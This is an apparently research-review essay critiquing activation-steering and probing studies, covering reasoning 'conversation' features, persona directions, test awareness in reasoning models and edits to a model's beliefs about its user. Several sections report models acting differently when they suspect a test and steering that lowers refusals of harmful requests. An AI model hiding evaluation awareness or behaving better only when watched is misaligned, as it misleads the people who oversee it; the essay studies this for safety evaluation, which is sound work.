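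Kim and colleagues estimated how much of steering's effect on accuracy comes from four strategies: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. They report a direct effect of 0.228 and an indirect effect through the strategies of 0.066, so the strategies account for about 22% of the total effect.

The "direct" effect is the part that doesn't pass through those four counts. It could come from longer traces, better arithmetic or checks the judge missed, as well as from dialogue. Conversational behaviors weren't among the intermediate steps, so the analysis can't show how much of the gain came through them. The indirect effect is uncertain too. The researchers controlled the steering but not the number of checks in each trace, and whatever gave one steered trace more checks than another may also have made it more accurate.

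At equal trace length, steering also activated about 316 more distinct features labeled as related to personality and 391 more labeled as related to expertise. Relative to the size of each category, the personality features increased more, which slightly favors the idea of varied characters. But one feature that became more active is described as "informal expressions of confusion or frustration", and a model that keeps writing "Hmm" and "Wait" would activate it without having several characters.

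### What sparse features tend to pick up

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that researchers associate with reasoning respond to a few words rather than to reasoning. For each of the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary text, they inserted the tokens that most activate it into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made between 45% and 90% of the features more active.

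One of the models was a distilled DeepSeek model of the kind that Kim and colleagues steered. In that model, 77 of the 100 features responded to inserted tokens when the traces were about mathematics, and 59 did when the traces covered general questions. Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features from across all the models that hadn't responded. They used a language model to write ordinary text that activated these features and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

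They didn't test feature 30939, and for the DeepSeek model they used a different layer and a different autoencoder, so their results don't show that the feature's label is wrong. The term "discourse marker" already describes certain words. Inferring a society of speakers from a discourse marker needs more evidence.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. They treat a reasoning activation as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus variation spread over many directions. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every feature it uses. In their simplified model, this penalty shrinks each coordinate toward zero by λ/2 and removes any coordinate smaller than λ/2. If variation of total size b is spread over m directions, each coordinate has a typical size of b/√m.

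With b = 1 and λ/2 = 0.1, spreading the variation over 25 directions gives coordinates a typical size of 0.2, and the penalty leaves most of them in place. Spreading it over 400 directions gives a typical size of 0.05, and the penalty removes about 95% of them. The penalty doesn't remove the cue in either case because the cue lies in a single direction. If this simplified model is right, an autoencoder would find a feature for "Oh!" more easily than one for a skeptical pharmacist, who could object in many different ways.

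Steering with reasoning features doesn't reliably improve reasoning either. Ma and colleagues amplified three such features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and found no improvement on the two benchmarks they used. They describe the changes as minimal in their abstract, but amplifying one feature cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%.

One experiment could test whether the effect of steering feature 30939 depends on the model writing "Oh", "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words. The researcher steers the model while preventing it from writing them. If accuracy falls back to about 27%, those words are a necessary part of the effect.

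In the other, the researcher takes the first half of each steered trace, if it doesn't yet contain the solution, and has an unsteered model finish it. If this works as well as continued steering, steering has its effect through the text it produces. Rewriting that text as a monologue, as proposed for the training dialogues, would then show whether separate voices matter here.

### Eight personas in four models

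Herrmann and colleagues based their eight personas on Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 theory of how people solve mathematical problems. They turned each of his stages into a character, so reading the problem became the interpreter, exploring became the explorer, and giving the answer became the arbiter. Projecting the model's activations at every token onto the eight persona directions produces eight curves, which they call a polylogue.

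To compare the curves with the text, they had a language model assign one persona to each paragraph of a trace. They then ranked the eight personas by average projection over that paragraph. A paragraph scores 1 if the assigned persona ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. Random rankings would score 0.34 on average. A frequency baseline always ranks the personas from most to least common in the traces of the model being studied.

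| Model | Score of the frequency baseline | Score of the persona projections | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The projections beat the frequency baseline in just two of the four models, and only slightly. The frequency baseline also ignores where a paragraph comes in the trace. Because the interpreter dominates the opening paragraphs and the arbiter the closing ones, a baseline that used only position would probably score higher, and might beat the projections in all four models.

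Qwen's score of 0.35 is barely above chance. Its persona vectors came from layer 0, at the start of the network. If the projections also came from that layer, the activations would have contained little information about anything beyond the current token.

The explorer almost never appears in the text of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model, yet the explorer direction stays active in it. The model may explore without writing it down, or the direction may also respond to other things. Herrmann and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the projections alone can't distinguish between them.

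### What the random directions take away

The researchers also used the curves to predict whether a trace would end in the right answer. They divided each trace into 20 parts, averaged each persona's projection within each part, and added features such as the projection at the final token. As a control, they replaced the eight persona directions with eight random ones and processed them identically. For the distilled DeepSeek model, prediction accuracy was 75% with either set. For Phi-4-reasoning, it was 81% with the persona directions and 80% with the random ones.

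Random directions can predict correctness because a broad difference between activations shows up in almost any projection. If traces that end in wrong answers tend to be longer or more confused, eight random directions will pick up some of that difference. The control therefore shows that predicting correctness is not good evidence that a direction represents a planner or a verifier. The activations still contain information about correctness, and a persona could still matter in some other way.

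Herrmann and colleagues accept that the meaning of the personas doesn't explain the prediction, but argue that the personas make it easier to interpret. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the strongest predictor is the projection onto the monitor direction at the final token, with a coefficient of −0.74. They interpret this to mean that a model still monitoring its reasoning at the end tends to be wrong.

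That interpretation may be false even if the prediction is accurate. Some of the directions, including those for the solver and the verifier, overlap heavily, and a regression that keeps only a few features may select one direction from an overlapping group and discard the rest. The selected feature's name is then weak evidence of which persona matters.

The monitor result could also come from the researchers' cap of 3,072 tokens per response. A trace that reaches the cap stops in the middle of its reasoning, often without an answer, so any sign of unfinished work at the final token would predict an error. Final-token features are among the strongest predictors for all three reasoning models, but none is among the top five for the instruction-tuned model, which probably reached the cap less often. Repeating the analysis without the truncated traces would test this explanation.

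In the steering experiment, Herrmann and colleagues took the strongest predictors that were tied to a specific persona and paragraph, then added or subtracted that persona's direction in that paragraph. In one example, adding the arbiter's direction in the fourth paragraph made the distilled DeepSeek model stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution. This shows that the direction can change behavior, although a direction that simply meant "finish" would have the same effect.

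Steering raised accuracy in three models by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 points, or about 4, 11 and 22 more correct answers out of 504. The 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 6 points if the samples were independent. It may be smaller here because both conditions use the same questions, but the researchers report no significance estimates. Phi-4-reasoning lost 14.5 points, or about 73 correct answers. Averaged over the four models, steering lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

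The steering may have been too strong for Phi-4-reasoning. Its coefficient was 2.5, the highest the researchers tried. They had chosen the layers and coefficients in an earlier phase using four personas, of which only the solver is among the final eight. They suggest choosing the layers and coefficients again and checking whether the steered text became less fluent or the personas appeared at the wrong time.

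The steering experiment compared steering only with no steering, so the random-direction control for prediction doesn't apply to it. Adding random directions in the same paragraphs would show whether the small gains depend on the personas. Swapping the personas between paragraphs would show whether it matters which persona the model receives in which paragraph.

### Controls for a steering claim

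| Control | Kim and colleagues, feature 30939 | Herrmann and colleagues, persona steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other directions | 300 random features of each type | None |
| Dose | Seven strengths, with ±15 dropped after accuracy fell | Five coefficients, compared on other personas |
| Both signs | Yes | The regression fixed each sign |
| Trace length | Adjusted for behavior counts, not for the headline accuracies | Responses capped at 3,072 tokens |
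| Models | One | Four, with mixed results |

Random directions are the usual control, but a weak one. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically around 1/√d, so random directions are almost perpendicular to the one under test. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured a typical cosine of only 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. If the chosen direction outperforms random ones, that shows little more than that it isn't arbitrary.

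Luo and colleagues tested a direction intended to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They compared it with 320 directions from each of three sources. Directions of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive to some than to others. They therefore adjusted each direction's strength until all of them changed the output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

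The sycophancy direction had an average effect of 4.23 on the model's preference between two answers. For random directions, 95% of the effects were below 2.35. For random mixtures of the eight main directions in which the activations vary, 95% were below 3.84, about nine-tenths of the sycophancy direction's effect. So a direction can have a much larger effect than random directions even if much of that effect comes from patterns it shares with many other directions.

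The closest comparison used the same pairs of examples but swapped the positive and negative labels at random within each pair:

v(shuffled) = (1/n) Σ εᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻), with each εᵢ equal to +1 or −1 at random

Four of these 320 directions had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction failed the strict statistical threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction, so shuffling had left them very similar to it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines, because failing to beat near-copies doesn't show that the real direction lacks the intended meaning.

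Comparing a steering direction with other structured directions, not just a random one, can reverse the conclusion that its effect is specific. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered models with directions for particular tasks. In a Qwen model, the target direction had a normalized effect of 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three structured directions that should have been irrelevant scored between 0.61 and 0.67. In a Llama model, the target scored 0.82 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09.

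The same work tests whether a direction changes the task or just favors certain outputs by changing which output labels stand for which answers. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match. A comparable test for a persona would change how the model has to express itself. If a "skeptic" direction increases objections only when the model can write "Wait", it may be a direction for that word.

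Doses need a common scale, because a coefficient of 2 can be a slight push in one layer and an overwhelming one in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the typical length r of an activation in that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

A researcher should report results over a range of steering strengths η, including those at which the model breaks down, and test the chosen strength on new questions.

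Subtracting a direction should usually have the opposite effect from adding it, as Luo and colleagues found when the effect went from 4.23 to −3.90. A rarely active feature is a reasonable exception. But if adding and subtracting a planner direction both improve accuracy, the improvement probably has little to do with planning.

To measure general damage from steering, Raj steered four models toward or away from seven behaviors and chose strengths that lowered scores on three standard benchmarks by no more than a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% for a limit of 3 points. Some settings still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover.

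A persona experiment needs the same kind of check on unrelated tasks, because a model that has become less fluent may also appear more hesitant or conflicted. The experiment also needs more than one model. The result for feature 30939 comes from one layer of one model on one type of puzzle, and no independent team appears to have repeated it. Herrmann and colleagues used four models, and without Phi-4-reasoning their results would have looked like a small but consistent success.

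## Separating awareness of an observer from other causes of refusal

Deleting "this may be a test" from a model's reasoning trace may not remove the suspicion from its activations, so several teams have steered the activations toward or away from awareness of a test and seen the model's safety behavior change. But a direction that represents awareness of a test may also represent refusal. Steering along it could then change how often the model refuses, even if awareness of an observer didn't cause the change.

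### Steering toward and away from a test

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organization, and the other an obviously fake one. A judging model marked passages in the reasoning traces where the tested model suspected a test, and passages from traces where it suspected neither a test nor a fictional scenario. They trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of passage. They then found the 800 rows of the network's weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, and steered the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction.

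The edits strongly affected what the models wrote. On held-out requests, the share of QwQ-32B's traces that expressed suspicion of a test rose from 17.7% to 57.9% with one edit and fell to 0.8% with the other. The researchers measured behavior on 150 new pairs of requests, such as forging a transcript for Stanford University or for "Test University", by counting how often the model called the tool offered in the prompt.

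| Model | Institution in the request | Steered away from a test | Unmodified | Steered toward a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Fake | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fake | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fake | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

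With 150 requests per cell, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 7 to 11 percentage points, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The larger changes conflict between models. QwQ-32B carried out more harmful requests when steered toward awareness of a test, whereas Qwen3-32B carried out about twice as many when steered away from it.

The QwQ-32B result is surprising because suspicion of a safety test usually went with more refusal in the insertion and removal experiments. The edit likely produced this result by changing two beliefs at once. It also raised the share of traces in which QwQ-32B recognized a fictional scenario from 32.0% to 71.2%. A model that concludes a university doesn't exist may treat forging its transcripts as harmless, and even the unmodified model complied far more often when the institution was fake.

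The measure of behavior is also crude. Any non-empty tool call counted as carrying out the request, even if the model filled it with harmless content. For the original requests and HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a judging model decided whether the model had complied. Steering made no significant difference in these tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes steering the model with its internal features, including one labeled "fake or suspicious content". In one scenario, the model controlled an industrial site. Without steering, it wrote that this appeared to be a test and declined to take part. With the feature inhibited, it kept maximizing production after learning that the site was poisoning people downstream. According to Transformer's news report on these experiments, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing such features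 made the model mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. Anthropic found that the model still behaved at least about as well as its predecessors in all these experiments.

The feature's label suggests another explanation. A model that is less sensitive to suspicious content might follow a dubious instruction more readily, whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. Anthropic also points out that the effect needn't involve strategic deception, since recognizing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

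*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda trained a model to write Python type hints during tests but not in ordinary use, then reduced the hints by steering it toward ordinary use. Type hints have nothing to do with refusing, so an overlap with refusal can't explain this result. But because the researchers trained the model to link hints with tests, the experiment shows only that steering can control a behavior that depends on recognizing a test. It doesn't show whether refusals in ordinary models depend on that recognition.

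### When steering changes refusal more than awareness

Feng and colleagues applied the steering direction from Hua's team to QwQ-32B on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use tools. Steering the model away from awareness of being tested lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%. The share of runs that mentioned a test fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, which could be due to chance. Even if every lost mention had led to one fewer refusal, this would explain only 3.0 points of the 7.9-point drop in refusals. The rest must come from awareness that the model didn't write down, or from something else the direction represents, such as a general tendency to refuse.

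*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) describes an attempt to separate a model's recognition of its situation from its choice of action, using a model trained to behave differently during tests. It splits the usual steering direction into a part for each. Steering with a direction for recognition increased test-like behavior without a proportional increase in mentions of a test. Awareness that a model doesn't write down can therefore affect its behavior, at least in a model trained to act on that awareness.

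The same work tried nine ways of building a direction for Kimi K2.5. One, which contrasted fiction with reality, changed harmfulness along with awareness, much as fictional cues did in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment. Another raised or lowered awareness depending on the sign but reduced harm at every strength, so the change in awareness probably did not cause the reduction.

### Finding the neurons behind the written suspicion

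Feng and colleagues worked with individual neurons instead of a single direction. Many layers of the network contain a block whose output is a sum over neurons:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The activation aⱼ depends on the text, while the vector wⱼ is fixed after training and determines what neuron j adds to the model's internal state. QwQ-32B has about 1.77 million such neurons.

The researchers ran QwQ-32B five times on 176 AgentHarm tasks. A judging model picked out sentences that suspected a test, leaving out those that only suspected a fictional scenario. For each neuron, the researchers compared these sentences with the rest of the same traces:

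d = (mean activation in test sentences − mean activation elsewhere) / standard deviation

In an invented example, a neuron averages 0.9 in test sentences and 0.3 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its d is 1.5. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of d and selected the top 1,000 to 30,000.

Comparing sentences within the same traces prevents differences between requests from dominating the selection. Refusal wording is also unlikely to dominate it, because only 3 of the 147 test sentences contained any. But many of these sentences may have expressed caution in other ways, and the method can't separate neurons for caution from neurons for tests.

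The researchers fixed each selected neuron at its average activation outside the test sentences, from the start of the prompt to the end of the answer. The neuron in the example would stay at 0.3. This removes the neuron's extra activity when the model suspects a test but keeps its usual contribution. As a control, they chose the same number of neurons from each layer at random, excluding the 50,000 highest-ranked, and fixed those at their own averages.

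Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced mentions of a test from between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons instead had little effect. The result held in QwQ-32B and in three versions of OLMo 3. Scores on science, mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same, but with roughly 100 questions per benchmark and two runs, these evaluations could have missed a modest decline.

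On AgentHarm, fixing 1,000 neurons removed many of QwQ-32B's mentions of a test but barely changed how often it refused. Refusals fell as the researchers fixed more neurons, and kept falling after the mentions had nearly disappeared. The loss of these mentions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in refusals.

### Refusals in runs that never mention a test

A more direct check used SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful requests, with three runs per request. The researchers kept only the cases where QwQ-32B mentioned no test both before and after they fixed the selected neurons. Fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the refusal rate from 0.565 to 0.464, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 0.545. Because the model never wrote that it suspected a test in these cases, the removal of such statements can't explain the drop.

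The control isn't perfectly matched, because 5% to 9% of its runs mentioned a test, which may have raised its refusal rate. Even if 9% mentioned one and all of those refused, the remaining runs would have refused at a rate of about 0.50, still above 0.464.

Fixing neurons at their average activity outside test sentences changes even runs that contain no test sentences. One possible reason is that the average covers many requests, and a neuron may be more active for a dangerous request than for a mild one. Fixing the neuron removes that difference. Such a neuron might respond to danger, even if its activity also rises when the model suspects a test.

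The selected neurons appear to have several functions. The researchers looked at which words 20 of the most selective neurons make more likely. Nine mainly promoted words such as "test" and "testing", one promoted "refuse", "avoid" and "safeguard", and about five had no clear theme.

### Three routes to refusal

Fixing these neurons could reduce refusals by three routes:

- **The written statement.** The trace no longer says that this may be a test, and the model reads the trace when it answers.
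- **Unwritten awareness.** The model's internal representation of a test becomes weaker, whether or not it would have written about one.
- **The direct push.** The neurons' output vectors point partly toward refusal, so fixing the neurons removes some of that push.

To isolate the direct push, Feng and colleagues found a refusal direction r in each layer in the same way as a persona vector, by contrasting requests the model usually refuses with ones it usually answers. Fixing the neurons changes a layer's output by some amount Δ. In a second version of the intervention, the researchers removed the part of Δ that lies along r, which leaves the push toward refusal in that layer as it was:

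Δ′ = Δ − ⟨r, Δ⟩ r, where r has length 1

They then compared the refusal rates on SorryBench under three conditions: A, the unmodified model; B, with the neurons fixed; and C, with the neurons fixed but the push preserved. For each run, let a be 1 if the model refuses under A and 0 otherwise, and let c be the same for C. With n runs in total, the change in the refusal rate R is

R(B) − R(A) = (1/n) Σ (c − a) over runs that mention a test under A
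 + (1/n) Σ (c − a) over runs that don't
 + R(B) − R(C)

The first sum estimates the effect of losing the written statement. Feng and colleagues argue that this estimate is an upper bound because fixing the neurons also weakens unwritten awareness in those runs. The second sum covers runs that had no written statement, so it combines the effects of unwritten awareness and any other internal disturbance. The last difference measures the direct push, since B and C differ only in whether the intervention preserves it. The two sums add up to R(C) − R(A), so the equation always holds.

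With 10,000 neurons fixed, the refusal rate was 0.597 under A, 0.540 under B and 0.573 under C. Preserving the push therefore recovered 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points lost between A and B. The table gives the shares of the decrease, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal rate | Written statement | Unwritten awareness and other changes | Direct push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
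| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The written statement's share is small, and its intervals include zero. This may be partly because only 108 of the 1,320 unmodified runs mentioned a test, but the effect is also small within those runs. Dividing the written statement's contribution by the fraction of all runs that these make up gives a drop in refusals of only about 3 to 6 points.

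However, QwQ-32B originally refused in 93.5% of those 108 runs, so many of the requests probably gave it several reasons to refuse. A written suspicion could matter more for requests that the model might either answer or refuse, like those Zhuang and Aranguri chose for their insertion experiment.

The share of 39% to 47% is only an upper bound for unwritten awareness, because fixing neurons can also lower refusals through general disturbance. In the runs without any mention of a test, fixing 5,000 random neurons lowered refusals by 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the selected ones, so general disturbance could account for much of the share with 5,000 neurons. Fixing 20,000 random neurons didn't lower refusals at all, so this kind of disturbance is a less likely explanation there.

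The direct push accounts for 48% to 57%, but it may still depend on awareness. Recognizing a test might make the neurons more active, and their output might then push the model to refuse. If the neurons respond just as strongly to a dangerous request when nothing suggests a test, the push is a cause separate from awareness. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could add and remove cues of a test while keeping the request the same, and measure how much the neurons' output along r changes.

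The estimate of the push also depends on how one defines the refusal direction. With a single direction from layer 44 instead of one per layer, the push's share was 35% and 55% for the two larger sets of neurons. One direction per layer is unlikely to capture everything that leads to refusal, and any push the method misses would count toward the second sum. The decomposition has also been tried on only one model and one benchmark. The method can remove written suspicions in OLMo 3 too, but that doesn't show that the shares would be similar.

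### Looking for awareness that the model doesn't write down

Splitting the second sum further would require a reliable measure of unwritten awareness. Feng and colleagues built a probe from texts labeled as coming from testing or deployment. Given one new text of each kind, it would rank the one from testing higher about 81% of the time. Holding 30,000 selected neurons at fixed values lowered the probe's score by 1.98 on prompts, before any reasoning had begun. Doing the same to random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so over half of the apparent loss of awareness also occurred with neurons not selected for their connection to tests.

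Such a measure is increasingly needed because what models write can be misleading. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures on two Claude models. When questioned after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A falling rate of mentions therefore doesn't show that a model recognizes fewer tests. Questioning a model afterward can also be misleading, because the question may prompt it to notice something it hadn't considered while working.

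Internal signals have so far predicted natural behavior only weakly. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, features related to test awareness distinguished good behavior from bad better than chance, but they explained little of the variation. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

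In the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, but its correlation with written awareness (mentions of a test in the response) never exceeded 0.19. This low correlation overstates the disagreement, because the models rarely mentioned a test. If a share p of responses mentions one, even a probe that ranked all of those responses above the rest would have a rank correlation of only √(3p(1 − p)). This maximum is about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (6.1% of responses) and 0.07 for the one that did so least often (0.17%). Random directions are a better comparison, and in four of the six models they matched written awareness at least as well as the probe did.

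Steering along the same probe's direction nevertheless made three of the models write more about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Donnelly and colleagues found a similar gap between steering and prediction with a more controlled method. They trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, but not to mention this belief in its reasoning. They could then use the symbol as a label for awareness that didn't appear in the trace.

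They tested three kinds of detector on activations from before the symbol appeared: probes, a lens that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. The version of each kind with the best median score across four sets of prompts had a median of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this success was probably due to formatting. On one benchmark, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol almost perfectly.

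One of the probes, which used a direction from Hua's team, predicted the symbol no better than chance (a score of 0.44) on a set of prompts containing cues of a test. Yet steering along this direction raised the symbol's frequency on the same prompts from 4.8% to 45.7%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Pushing activations far along a direction can evidently produce a behavior that natural variation along it doesn't predict. This also limits what the earlier steering experiments can show, because a direction that changes refusals under steering may explain few of those that occur naturally.

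The model added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on a multiple-choice knowledge exam but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, although the original Qwen model had suspected the purpose of the request in 14% of its HarmBench traces. The symbol therefore mostly marks questions that look like an exam, so the detectors' failures are weaker evidence about the suspicion most relevant to refusal, which is that somebody is checking whether the model will agree to something harmful.

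## Changing what the model believes about its user or grader

A researcher can also change what the model believes about its user or grader, without editing the trace. In the dose question, the researcher could make the model believe the user is a nurse instead of a worried parent, or teach it that graders reward referrals to a doctor. The model then writes its own trace, and the researcher compares the answers. "Belief" here means only that the model answers questions and acts as if something were true.

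A model forms its impression of a user during the conversation, so researchers look for that impression in the model's activations and edit it there. Its general beliefs about what graders want come from training, so researchers change them with further training.

### Reading and editing guesses about the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat window that shows users what the model has inferred about them and lets them change those inferences. The model was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the inferences covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

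To get training conversations with users whose attributes were known, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 of them, with instructions such as to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. They appended the beginning of a sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and trained reading probes on the activations at its last token. This prompts the model to guess, so a high score doesn't show that the model would have made the guess while answering an ordinary question. They also trained control probes at the end of the user's last message, just before the model replies.

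They edited the belief by adding a probe's direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29 while the model wrote its answer. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two contrasting values, for example female and male. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to the two values, which it could do correctly half the time by guessing.

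| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading probe: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probe: answers matched after steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe: answers matched after steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers, succeeding on 117 of 120 questions compared with 105 for the other probes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that read the concept best was not the one that changed it best. So if a probe reads a user attribute well but fails to change the answers, the model may still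 use that attribute, and the researcher may have the wrong direction.

When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After an edit meant to make it treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights were available. Believing that a user has little money is a reason to recommend cheaper flights, but not to say that direct flights are unavailable. The false claim is easier to explain if the direction used in the edit makes all talk of cheap travel more likely, although the model might also have been steering a poorer user away from expensive tickets.

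### How much the wording gives away

Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that they weren't simply picking up information from the raw text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by measuring how well the text predicts the attributes without the model. He compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

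share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For these conversations, the floor came from a classifier that used only n-grams (short sequences of words or characters) and identified the attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. Every reading probe scored within the classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored below the classifier's estimated accuracy.

The instructions asked for conversations that reveal the attribute, so the n-gram classifier can usually identify it from the wording alone. A probe can score only slightly higher than a baseline this high. If the classifier scores 95% and the probe 97%, each on 600 conversations, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so the probe's advantage could be due to chance. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

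A better test is to change the source of the conversations. When Garg trained the n-gram classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. A probe that stayed at 97% after the same switch would be detecting something beyond the wording that the two models' conversations share. Probes for whether a statement is true have passed a similar test. An n-gram classifier trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

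Garg's criticism applies to the accuracies but not to the steering results, since a text classifier can't change what the model writes. It is still unclear what the steered directions represent.

### Asking the model what it thinks of its users

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get around safety training, rather than inventing users. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of whoever had written each one, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They treated the probabilities the model gave the options, averaged over different orderings, as its belief. The researchers didn't need to know who the users really were, because they were studying the model's opinion of them.

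They then trained two maps between the activations and a much shorter list of numbers. The read map A compresses the activation h at the end of a conversation, which has about 4,000 numbers, into a user vector v with 128. The write map B adds this vector to the activation of a second copy of the model, which sees the question about the user but not the conversation:

v = A h(conversation)

h′(question) = h(question) + B v

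Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The second copy doesn't receive the conversation, so any correct information about this user in its answers must have come through v.

To change a belief, the researchers steered the model with a difference in average v, such as the difference between users the model took to be female and users it took to be male. Across 86 such changes in Llama-3.1-8B, steering flipped 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers. The same procedure with uncompressed activations flipped 21%, and a random vector flipped 13%. In Qwen3-8B, the user vectors flipped only about twice as many answers as the random vector, which flipped 27%. The researchers report results for each method at the steering strength that worked best, so all of these rates are somewhat optimistic.

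The flipped answers are limited evidence, because the write map was trained to control answers to these same questions. Free text is a better test, and in the published examples the edits changed a story's protagonist and a film recommendation. But if an edit meant to make the model believe the user is female also makes a story's protagonist female, the direction may represent women in general rather than a belief about the user.

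Steering Llama's belief about one user attribute also flipped 37% of its answers about the other twelve. Some of this may be reasonable, since anyone who learns that a user is rich should also revise their guess about the user's education. To check, a researcher could tell the model the user's income directly and see which other answers change. If steering also changes answers that this statement does not, it is doing more than correcting one fact about the user.

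### Does the model refuse the user or the request?

Holmov and colleagues claim that refusal depends on what the model believes the user intends. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward believing the user was benign while it responded to requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random vectors of the same size had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the user's gender.

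The model may have interpreted the requests differently even though their wording stayed the same. The researchers computed the intent direction by comparing texts whose writers the model judged benign with texts whose writers it judged adversarial, and many of the adversarial texts probably came from the prompts designed to get around safety training. The two sets of texts differ in what they ask for as well as in who seems to be asking, so the direction could represent whether the request is harmless instead of whether the user is benign. Gender is a poor control for this because it has little to do with harm.

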